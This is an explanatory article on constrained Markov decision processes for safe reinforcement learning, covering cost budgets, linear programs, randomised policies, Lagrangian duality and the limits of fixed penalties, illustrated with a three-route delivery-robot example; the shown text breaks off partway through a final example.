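# Constrained Markov decision processes: bounding a learning agent's expected cumulative risk, compared with penalties and multi-objective rewards

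## Background: agents, rewards and costs that add up

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker, or agent, that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. The agent should collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, the cost, within a stated limit. Cost usually stands for harm or hazard, such as collisions for a robot, lost packets for a network, or harmful answers for a chatbot. The model comes from operations research, and many researchers who train learning agents now use it to specify safety requirements. It adds the cost and its limit to an older model, the Markov decision process, from which it takes most of its vocabulary.

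### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward for each step. At each step the agent observes the current state and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions might be the directions it can drive, and the reward might be points for arriving minus points for every minute on the road.

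The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. If earlier events also matter, the designer has to include their effects in the state. For example, if a motor overheats after a long climb, the state has to include the motor's temperature.

The problem is hard because actions have consequences beyond the next reward. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a decision brings an immediate gain or loss and also changes what can happen afterwards, so the choice with the largest immediate profit may be a poor one. A robot that rushes to its first customer may have no charge left for the second. The agent therefore has to optimise a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy may be deterministic (always the same action in the same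 state) or randomised. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomised one, but this is no longer guaranteed when the agent must keep within a budget.

An episode is one run of the process, from a starting state until the agent reaches a state where the task ends or until a fixed number of steps has passed. (Some tasks never end, and then there is a single endless run.) The rewards along the way add up to the return, and the usual measure of a policy is its expected return:

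$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ (zero once the episode is over), and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choice of actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 at step 3 counts for $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$.

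Discounting expresses a preference for early rewards, and it can also keep the total reward finite when a run never ends. With a reward of 1 at every step, an endless run has an infinite undiscounted total, but the total is 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If every episode ends, the designer doesn't need to discount and can set $\gamma = 1$.

Expected return is an average over episodes, so a policy that earns 10 in half of its episodes and nothing in the other half has the same expected return as one that earns 5 every time. Treating the two policies as equal is often acceptable for reward. It is less obviously acceptable for harm, which constrained Markov decision processes also measure as an expected sum.

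### Learning by trial and error

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and there are not too many states, a computer can calculate the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning covers the case where nobody has specified those probabilities. The agent tries actions, observes the states and rewards that follow, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to more reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as suitable wherever it is easier to evaluate behaviour than to produce the best behaviour. For example, it is easy to check whether a parcel arrived and how long that took, but much harder to write out the right steering command for every street.

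An agent has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. In a simulator this uses only computing time, but on a real pavement a learning robot may hit somebody. Ray and colleagues call the problem of preventing such harm during learning "safe exploration". This is a separate requirement from the safety of the finished policy, and a method can meet either one without the other.

A table with one row per state is practical only for toy problems, since even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10000}$ possible values. The standard alternative is function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula with adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network. The learning algorithm then searches only the policies that the network can represent, which may not include the best one. Unlike in a table, an adjustment that improves behaviour in one state also changes behaviour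 in others, for better or worse. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained networks with thousands of parameters to control simulated walking robots.

### Why keep harm out of the reward?

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) gives the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure rises too high. The natural return for the agent controlling the plant is its yield. The reward is a single number, and a designer could make it very negative whenever something goes wrong. Geibel and Wysotzki find it inappropriate to use the same number for the plant's yield and for an explosion in which people may die.

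Geibel and Wysotzki also have a more practical objection. A large negative reward will generally steer the agent away from explosions, but the designer can't tell from it how likely an explosion still is. They wanted to set an acceptable probability of explosion and have the agent maximise yield while staying below it. They did not ask for the smallest possible risk, which for many plants would mean switching the plant off.

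Ray and colleagues make a related argument by distinguishing "do"s from "don't"s. A reward function for assembling one product may be useless for the next, while a cost function for hitting a human stays relevant whatever the robot is building. They offer this as a conjecture about how well learned costs would transfer between tasks, not as an experimental result.

The separate record is often simple. *ActSafe* (2024), a paper on learning under safety constraints, gives the example of a robot whose reward is the negative distance to its destination and whose cost is 1 for each collision with an obstacle. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated test environments for safe reinforcement learning, has similar yes-or-no costs for colliding, exceeding a speed limit, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted region. It also has graded costs that grow as the agent goes deeper into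 a hazard or rises further above a height limit. A total of graded costs, and therefore a budget for that total, is harder to interpret than a number of collisions.

*ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should aim for a better reward function instead of adding a cost function, which is one more thing to specify and requires a new learning objective. It proposes a way to estimate a penalty for unsafe states that makes the learned behaviour minimise the probability of reaching them. Designers then don't have to guess the penalty, but this is a different problem from the one Geibel and Wysotzki posed. An agent that minimises the probability of harm gives up any amount of reward for any reduction in that probability, whereas a budget lets the designer set how much risk is tolerable.

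The broader claim behind the disagreement is Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that CMDPs directly contradict the narrow reading of this hypothesis, that one reward function is enough for any problem. It also notes that real problems are usually easiest to state with several objectives. The software of an autonomous car, for instance, must balance safety, efficiency and comfort. Whether such a statement can always be translated back into a single reward is a mathematical question without a simple answer.

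Harm is just as hard to define when it is kept separate from the reward. If the cost function omits some kind of damage, the agent can do that damage and still stay within its budget.

### Risk as an expected sum

"Risk" here means the expected cumulative cost $J_c(\pi)$, which is the formula for expected return with the cost $c_t$ in place of the reward $r_t$. In finance, risk often means that returns vary a lot. A policy can be very risky in the first sense without being risky in the second. In a small grid world with goal squares and error squares, Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the errors as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible, because it fails very predictably.

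In one common case, the expected sum of costs is the probability of an event. Suppose that the cost is 1 when the event happens and 0 at all other times, that the event ends the episode, and that there is no discounting. Then the costs of an episode add up to 1 if the event occurs and to 0 if it does not, so if the event has probability $q$, the expected sum is also $q$. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for their "error states".

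Each condition is needed. If the event does not end the episode, the sum becomes an expected count. For example, if one episode in a hundred contains four collisions and the rest contain none, the expected number of collisions per episode is 0.04, but the probability of any collision is 0.01. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that, in general, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Limiting the expected count therefore also limits the probability, though perhaps much more strictly than the designer intended.

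Discounting errs in the other direction, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a collision at step 20 counts for about 0.36 instead of 1. A policy with an 11 per cent chance of colliding at that step would have a discounted cost of about 0.039, just inside a budget of 0.04. Researchers often discount costs because the mathematics is more convenient, so a reader should check whether a paper's budget limits the discounted or the undiscounted sum. Sums of costs below are undiscounted unless otherwise noted.

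### From queues to neural networks

Feinberg and Shwartz trace the theory of MDPs to the 1940s and 1950s, when Richard Bellman and others worked on inventory control, statistics and games. Until about the early 1980s, most research dealt with a single objective, which suits dynamic programming, the technique of solving a long problem by working backwards one step at a time. Limits on further objectives do not fit that technique directly, and they drew more attention later. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a controller that minimises one cost subject to limits on others, with delays, losses and throughput in communication systems as typical concerns. One of the first examples in Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* is the choice of an alternative route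 when the direct one is unavailable. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues extended this work to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. They presented what they described as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained problems that is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at every update. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a public set of test environments, and in the accompanying paper Ray and colleagues called the constrained MDP the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable. In 2024, Wachi and colleagues listed seven common ways to write a safety constraint, with the expected cumulative cost among the most popular. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers constrained MDPs in its chapter on safety, alongside methods that block unsafe actions outright.

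### A delivery robot with three routes

A very small example is enough to check most claims about budgets by hand. At the start of each episode, a delivery robot chooses one of three routes and drives it. The episode ends when the robot finishes the route or has a collision. Each episode therefore has at most one collision, so the expected number of collisions equals the probability of a collision. The rewards in the table are averages over all episodes on a route, including those that a collision cuts short.

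| Route | Expected reward per episode | Expected collisions per episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.10 |

The cost budget, written $d$, is 0.04 collisions per episode. Over 1,000 episodes that allows 40 collisions on average, whereas a robot that always took Fast would have about 100.

This is a simple MDP with one state in which the robot has a choice, three actions, and no later steps to discount. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, $p_S$, $p_M$ and $p_F$, for Slow, Middle and Fast. Its expected reward is $4p_S + 5.5p_M + 10p_F$ and its expected number of collisions is $0.04p_M + 0.10p_F$. For example, a robot that chooses Slow or Middle with equal probability averages a reward of 4.75 and 0.02 collisions per episode.

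The designer of this robot wants deliveries without collisions, and can handle the two in different ways. With a cost budget, the robot maximises reward among policies whose expected number of collisions is at most 0.04. With a fixed penalty, the designer chooses in advance how much to subtract from the reward for each collision, and the robot maximises the result. With a multi-objective design, reward and collisions remain separate scores, and the designer chooses a policy using a rule for comparing pairs of scores, such as a ranking of the objectives or a minimum level for each.

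OpenAI illustrates the difference between a penalty and a budget with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and then finds out how often the car crashes. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set an acceptable crash rate instead, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

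## The constrained problem: maximise reward within a cost budget

With a budget of 0.04 collisions per episode, the delivery robot cannot take Fast every time. The best single route within the budget is Middle, which earns 5.5 per episode with exactly 0.04 collisions, while Slow earns 4. The robot can earn more by taking Fast in 40 per cent of episodes and Slow in the other 60 per cent. On average, it then earns $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4 = 6.4$ per episode and has $0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.04$ collisions, the same as Middle.

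No policy within the budget earns a reward above 6.4. If a policy sometimes uses Middle, the designer can replace Middle with the 40/60 mixture, which has the same expected number of collisions and a higher reward. The best policy therefore uses only Slow and Fast. Moving one percentage point of probability from Slow to Fast adds 0.06 reward and 0.001 collisions, so the robot should take Fast as often as the budget allows, which is 40 per cent of the time.

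### The formal definition

Achiam and colleagues define a CMDP as an MDP with one or more extra cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, the limit is the cost budget $d$, and the feasible policies form the set

$$\Pi_d = \{\pi : J_c(\pi) \le d\}.$$

The problem is to find a feasible policy with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_d} J_r(\pi).$$

With several costs, a policy has to meet every limit. Some papers set minimum levels for extra rewards instead of maximum levels for costs, which is the same constraint with the signs reversed.

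Under this definition, a policy gets no credit for staying well below the budget. Two policies with the same expected return count as equally good even if one averages 0.01 collisions per episode and the other 0.04. A policy with an expected cost of 0.05 exceeds the budget and is ruled out, however high its expected return.

The feasible set can also be empty, as it would be if Fast were the robot's only route. With one budget, the designer can check for this by solving an ordinary MDP for the policy with the lowest expected cost and seeing whether that cost exceeds $d$.

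### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The three-route problem is easy because the robot makes only one choice. With several choices in a row, the expected cost is no longer a simple weighted sum of the policy's probabilities. Suppose the robot turns left at a junction with probability $p$. It reaches a dangerous lane only if it turns left, and then enters the lane with probability $q$, so its overall probability of entering is $pq$. A policy with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ never enters the lane, and neither does one with $p = 0$ and $q = 1$. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy with $p = q = 0.5$, which enters the lane in a quarter of episodes. Averaging the probabilities of two safe policies can therefore produce an unsafe one, which makes it awkward to search the feasible set directly.

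The standard remedy is to describe a policy by how often it does things. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ assigns to each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ the number

$$x_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Without discounting, this is the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the best policy of the delivery robot, the three numbers are 0.6 for Slow, 0 for Middle and 0.4 for Fast. (Many authors multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$ so that the numbers add up to 1.) If $r(s,a)$ and $c(s,a)$ are the average reward and cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

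$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x_\pi(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x_\pi(s,a).$$

Both are linear in the occupancy measure, so each entry contributes in proportion to its size and no unknowns are multiplied together. In the dangerous-lane example, the product $pq$ is now a single unknown, the frequency of entering the lane.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, since the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $P(s \mid s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after action $a'$ in state $s'$, the numbers have to satisfy one balance equation per state. Together with the budget, these equations give a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities:

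$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \ \text{ for every } s, \qquad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d.$$

Standard software solves linear programs quickly, and the designer can read the policy off the solution. In each state, the probability of an action is its share of the visits:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

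The policy can assign any action probabilities in states that the agent never visits. Like other direct calculations, this one needs known transition probabilities and a moderate number of states.

The same formula explains why the agent doesn't need a memory. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof that, in discounted problems, a policy doesn't have to use the past, for example by making the robot drive more carefully after a near miss. The formula converts the occupancy measure of any policy, with or without memory, into a policy that looks only at the current state. Once the action probabilities in each state are fixed, the balance equations have only one solution, so the new policy has the same occupancy measure as the old one, and therefore the same expected reward and expected cost. A memoryless policy that uses the same probabilities at every step is called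 stationary. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, reach the same conclusion for expected total costs over an infinite horizon, under some technical conditions.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The reason a CMDP may need randomisation when an ordinary MDP does not is geometric. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum describe the possible occupancy measures of a finite discounted problem as a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Its corners come from the deterministic stationary policies. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some corner.

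A cost budget cuts off part of the polytope and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge. For the delivery robot, the polytope is a triangle with corners Slow, Middle and Fast. The line of policies with exactly 0.04 collisions passes through Middle and crosses the edge from Slow to Fast 40 per cent of the way along. The policies within budget form a smaller triangle with corners Slow, Middle and the 40/60 mixture of Fast and Slow. Their rewards are 4, 5.5 and 6.4, so the best policy is the new corner, which is not deterministic.

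An optimal policy needs little randomness, however. Denardo and colleagues show that with $K$ constraints, some optimal policy mixes at most $K+1$ deterministic ones, and that one can order these so that each differs from the next in a single state. A robot crossing a city of thousands of junctions with one cost budget therefore needs to randomise at no more than one junction. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) gives a similar limit for problems about long-run averages, where the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states.

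Some problems need no randomisation at all. If the budget were 0.10, the robot could simply take Fast. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that deterministic policies are enough when no single state ever has a positive probability, as with a position or temperature that varies continuously. Variation in the environment can then do the work of a coin. For example, if the robot measures the wind speed very precisely before each trip, it can take Fast whenever the reading is in the lowest 40 per cent. (The wind must have no effect on collisions or rewards for the earlier arithmetic to hold.)

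### The best policy depends on where the agent starts

An ordinary MDP can have one policy that is best from every starting state, but a CMDP may have none, because its budget applies to an average over all starting states.

Suppose a dispatcher tosses a coin before each episode and sends the robot either to depot A, which has the usual three routes, or to depot B, which has only a route like Slow. The budget is still an average of 0.04 collisions per episode. Episodes from depot B have no collisions, so those from depot A can average 0.08, and the best policy there is to take Fast 80 per cent of the time. If all episodes started at depot A, the same policy would cause twice the permitted number of collisions. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) derives a similar dependence on where episodes start in an example with two states.

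This seems to violate Bellman's principle, a basic principle of dynamic programming, which says that an optimal policy's remaining decisions are optimal from any state the agent reaches. In the problem that starts at depot A with a budget of 0.04, taking Fast 80 per cent of the time exceeds the budget. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses a similar example by Haviv, who saw it as a defect of constrained MDPs. The paper argues that the policy remains optimal at each reachable state for a problem with a modified constraint, which at depot A is a budget of 0.08.

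The modified budget also makes it hard to solve a CMDP by working backwards. The designer can't tell how much risk is acceptable at depot A without knowing how much the robot takes at depot B, even though the robot never visits both in the same episode. The linear program avoids this difficulty by choosing the frequencies for all states together.

### Is it acceptable to leave safety to chance?

A randomised policy may be unwelcome even when it is optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* remarks that in many applications randomisation is "just too hard to sell". If a website chooses at random what each customer sees, customers may ask who is accountable for the result and how anyone can explain or reproduce it. Storing the random number generator's seed helps to reproduce a decision but not to justify it. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement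 Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes, and argues that artificial decision-makers should be predictable.

Randomising once per episode, instead of at each step, partly addresses the worry about erratic behaviour. The agent draws one of the deterministic policies at the start and follows it to the end. With suitable probabilities, the expected reward and cost stay the same. For discounted problems, Feinberg and Shwartz give another option in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), an optimal policy that randomises only during an initial period and then follows a fixed rule. *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies* (2010) improves their method for computing such policies, using an analysis of how the optimum changes with the cost limit.

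Neither option helps with accountability. If the robot hits someone on the Fast route, the reason it was there is still that a random draw sent it. A designer who finds this unacceptable can choose a deterministic policy, Middle. In the example this lowers the reward from 6.4 to 5.5 and leaves the expected number of collisions unchanged. The loss can be much larger in other problems. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has an example in which it equals the difference between the best and the worst policy.

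### Deterministic policies are hard to find

Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the computation much harder. With two or more constraints, even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, as Eugene Feinberg showed in *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000). A method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of well-known problems. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

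One of these famous problems is to decide whether a network of one-way streets has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* turns this question into a CMDP as follows:

1. Each junction is a state, and each street leaving it is an action that takes the agent to the next junction with certainty.
2. The agent starts at a chosen junction $s_0$ and receives a reward of 1 every time it leaves $s_0$. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is $\tfrac12$.
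3. A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same street out of a junction. The agent therefore either never returns to $s_0$, and its return is 1, or it returns every $n$ steps, and its return is $1 + (\tfrac12)^n + (\tfrac12)^{2n} + \dots = 1/(1 - (\tfrac12)^n)$.
4. If there are $N$ junctions, the return equals $1/(1 - (\tfrac12)^N)$ exactly when the round trip has $N$ steps. Such a trip has to visit every junction once.

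With four junctions, for instance, a full round trip has a return of $16/15 \approx 1.07$, while a trip through only three has a return of $8/7 \approx 1.14$. The designer can require a return of exactly $16/15$ with two constraints, one setting that value as the minimum and the other as the maximum. A method for determining whether any deterministic policy meets both constraints would also determine whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

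*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) uses the same construction with one cost budget and one minimum reward, setting the cost equal to the reward. The difficulty therefore arises even in the basic problem with a single budget. Checking that budget alone is easy, but finding the best deterministic policy is hard, because finding it would also show whether any deterministic policy within the budget reaches a given reward.

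NP-hardness rules out a fast exact method for all cases (unless the other famous problems have one too), but it does not rule out a good approximation. McMahan gives an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps that finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time, so its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. It swaps the roles of reward and cost, looking for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a given reward. For the delivery robot, the single route with the fewest collisions is Middle (0.04) if the reward must be at least 5.5, and Fast (0.10) if it must be at least 6. The highest reward for a single route within the budget is therefore 5.5. In longer problems, the algorithm tracks the reward still required in each state and rounds these requirements to limit how many there are. The rounding affects only the reward, so the resulting policy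 still meets the budget.

### The Lagrangian

If randomised policies are acceptable, there is another way to solve the constrained problem besides the linear program, and most learning algorithms build on it. It uses the Lagrangian, which combines reward and cost in one expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty in $L$ for each unit of expected cost above the budget, and a policy that stays below the budget receives a bonus at the same rate. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so maximising $L$ amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$.

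For any $\lambda$, the maximum of $L$ over all policies is an upper limit on what a feasible policy can earn. A feasible policy has $J_c(\pi) \le d$, so it pays no charge and its value of $L$ is at least its expected return. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ with the lowest such limit. For the delivery robot, $L$ is $4 + 0.04\lambda$ for Slow, $5.5$ for Middle and $10 - 0.06\lambda$ for Fast:

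| $\lambda$ | Slow | Middle | Fast | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 60 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 80 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The lowest upper limit is 6.4, at $\lambda^* = 60$, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy. The difference between the lowest upper limit and the best feasible reward is the duality gap, and strong duality holds when it is zero, as it is here. If the robot had to choose a single route, the best feasible reward would be 5.5 and the lowest upper limit would still be 6.4, so the gap would be 0.9.

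Strong duality is not obvious for CMDPs in general, because the expected return is not a concave function of the policy's probabilities, as the product $pq$ in the example with the dangerous lane illustrates. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove it for unrestricted policies, including problems with continuous states and actions, under two assumptions. The rewards and costs must be bounded, and the problem must satisfy Slater's condition, which requires some policy with an expected cost strictly below the budget. The distance between the budget and the lowest achievable expected cost is the Slater margin:

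$$\zeta = d - \min_\pi J_c(\pi).$$

For the robot, $\zeta = 0.04$, because Slow has no collisions.

The proof uses $V(d)$, the highest expected return within a budget of $d$. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so for any two budgets, some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the best policies for each budget. Its cost is at most the average of the two budgets, and its return is the average of the two best returns. The best return for the average budget is therefore at least that high. The same argument works for any other weighting, so $V$ is concave, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then gives a zero duality gap whenever Slater's condition holds.

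Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that there is no gap between the linear program and its dual for problems with countably many states. Hernández-Lerma and González-Hernández (2000) gave conditions for the same result in more general spaces with unbounded costs. All these theorems concern unrestricted policies, so there may be a gap when a neural network can represent only some policies.

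The Slater margin also limits how large the multiplier can be. When the gap is zero, no policy has a value of $L(\pi,\lambda^*)$ above $V(d)$. For the safest policy, with expected return $J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}})$, this means that $J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}}) + \lambda^*\zeta \le V(d)$, and therefore

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V(d) - J_r(\pi_{\text{safe}})}{\zeta}.$$

For the robot, the right-hand side is $(6.4 - 4)/0.04 = 60$, so the bound is exact. In general, a budget that even the safest policy barely meets may require a very large multiplier.

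### The multiplier as a price

The optimal multiplier measures how much reward a slightly larger budget would bring. For any budget up to 0.10, the robot's best policy mixes Slow and Fast, and

$$V(d) = 4 + 60d.$$

The slope of this line is $\lambda^* = 60$, in units of reward per expected collision. Raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.05 therefore adds $0.01 \times 60 = 0.6$ to the expected reward. Direct calculation gives the same increase, because the robot can now take Fast half the time and earn $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$ instead of 6.4. Above a budget of 0.10, $\lambda^*$ falls to zero because the robot already takes Fast every time.

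Raising the budget slightly can change the reward by a different amount than lowering it equally. If Middle earned 7 instead of 5.5, it would be the best choice at a budget of 0.04. Raising the budget to 0.05 would let the robot replace some trips on Middle with trips on Fast, adding 0.5 to the reward. Lowering it to 0.03 would force some trips onto Slow, reducing the reward by 0.75. At 0.04, every $\lambda$ from 50 to 75 would therefore solve the dual problem. Because $V$ is concave, the gain per unit of budget stays the same or falls as the budget grows, so multiplying $\lambda^*$ by a large increase in the budget may overestimate the gain.

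The figure of 60 comes from the routes and the budget, not from a judgement of how bad a collision is. It means that, under the chosen budget, the robot gives up 60 units of reward at the margin to prevent one expected collision. The designer cannot replace the budget by subtracting 60 from the reward for each collision, because Slow, Fast and every mixture of the two would then score the same, and the penalty alone would give the robot no reason to stop at 40 per cent.

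## Fixed penalties: when they match a budget and when they do not

A coefficient of 60 leaves the delivery robot indifferent between Slow and Fast, so a designer who wants to keep everything in one reward might try other values. The robot then maximises the expected total of the regularised reward

$$r - \lambda c.$$

Here the designer fixes the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ before training, whereas an algorithm adjusts the multiplier of the Lagrangian. The average score per trip is 4 on Slow, $5.5 - 0.04\lambda$ on Middle and $10 - 0.10\lambda$ on Fast.

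| $\lambda$ | Slow | Middle | Fast | Best choice | Collisions per 1,000 episodes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 5.5 | 10 | Fast | 100 |
| 40 | 4 | 3.9 | 6 | Fast | 100 |
| 59 | 4 | 3.14 | 4.1 | Fast | 100 |
| 60 | 4 | 3.1 | 4 | Slow, Fast or any mixture | 0 to 100 |
| 61 | 4 | 3.06 | 3.9 | Slow | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | Slow | 0 |

When $\lambda$ is below 60, the robot always takes Fast and has 2.5 times as many collisions as the budget allows. Above 60, it always takes Slow and gives up 2.4 units of reward to avoid a risk that the designer was willing to accept. Middle is never the best choice, because it beats Slow only when $\lambda$ is below 37.5 and beats Fast only when $\lambda$ is above 75. No coefficient makes the mixture of 40 per cent Fast and 60 per cent Slow the only optimal choice.

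If Middle earned 7, any coefficient between 50 and 75 would make it the single best choice, so the designer would not need an exact value. Middle would then be a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures. A weighted sum can single out a corner, but not the 40/60 mixture, because the mixture lies partway along an edge.

### When the right policy ties with wrong ones

The same thing happens in any CMDP whose best policy has to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that a fixed penalty coefficient turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, where at least one deterministic policy is always optimal. The randomised policy that solves the CMDP can therefore at most tie with deterministic policies that do not solve it.

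The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each move with equal probability, she breaks even on average whatever she plays. But if she plays anything other than an even random mix, Bob can change his play and start winning. The coefficient has Bob's role for the robot. An algorithm that adjusts the coefficient would raise it if the robot took Fast too often and lower it if the robot took Fast too rarely, so the coefficient would stay at 60 only under the 40/60 mixture. A fixed coefficient does not push the robot towards 40 per cent in this way.

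*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two constraints. An agent patrols three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it has to go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. The task never ends, and in the long run the agent must spend at least a third of its time in $R_1$, at least a third in $R_2$, and otherwise as much as possible in $R_0$. One solution is to choose between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal because the two requirements leave at most a third for $R_0$.

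Now suppose that the designer drops the requirements and instead pays the agent 1 for each step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$:

| Weights | Highest-scoring policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to $R_0$ at every opportunity | Half the time in $R_0$, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ cannot both get a third |
| One at least 1 and larger than the other | Avoid the place with the smaller weight | That place gets no time |
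| Equal and above 1 | Avoid $R_0$ | $R_0$ gets no time |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy | Anything from the ideal patrol to never leaving $R_1$ |

Weights of 1 are the optimal multipliers, and the duality gap is zero. Every policy earns 1 per step with these weights, and subtracting the two required thirds gives an upper limit of $1 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$ on the share of time in $R_0$, which the coin-tossing patrol achieves. The dual problem therefore gives the best patrol's value but not how to carry it out. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state the general rule that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, but the converse may be false.

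They conclude that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that regularised rewards cannot. This is true if solving a problem means specifying a reward for which every optimal policy does the task. But the weights don't rule out the right policy, since an agent with both weights at 1 could still find it by luck. They propose to keep adjusting the weights while the agent is running, so that it moves to a place when it has spent too little time there.

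### When the right policy never scores best

Restricting the policies can prevent the best one within the budget from even tying for the highest score. If the robot has to keep to one route, the best route within the budget is Middle, which does not score highest at any coefficient. It comes closest at 60, where it scores 0.9 below the highest-scoring route. This difference is the duality gap for single routes.

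A plot of reward against collisions shows why. The straight line from Slow to Fast passes through a reward of 6.4 at 0.04 collisions, and Middle lies below that line at 5.5. Maximising a weighted sum never selects a policy that lies below the line between two others, because one of those two always scores higher. If the robot may randomise, it can reach points on the line by mixing Slow and Fast, but the problem is again that the policies tie.

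Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against fixed penalties as the default in deep learning, use a very short example of such a dent. The task is to choose a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ that minimises $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level, say 0.6. Since $\cos x$ falls and $\sin x$ rises as $x$ grows, the solution is the largest allowed $x$, which is about 0.64, where $\cos x = 0.8$. The penalised version is to minimise

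$$\cos x + \lambda \sin x.$$

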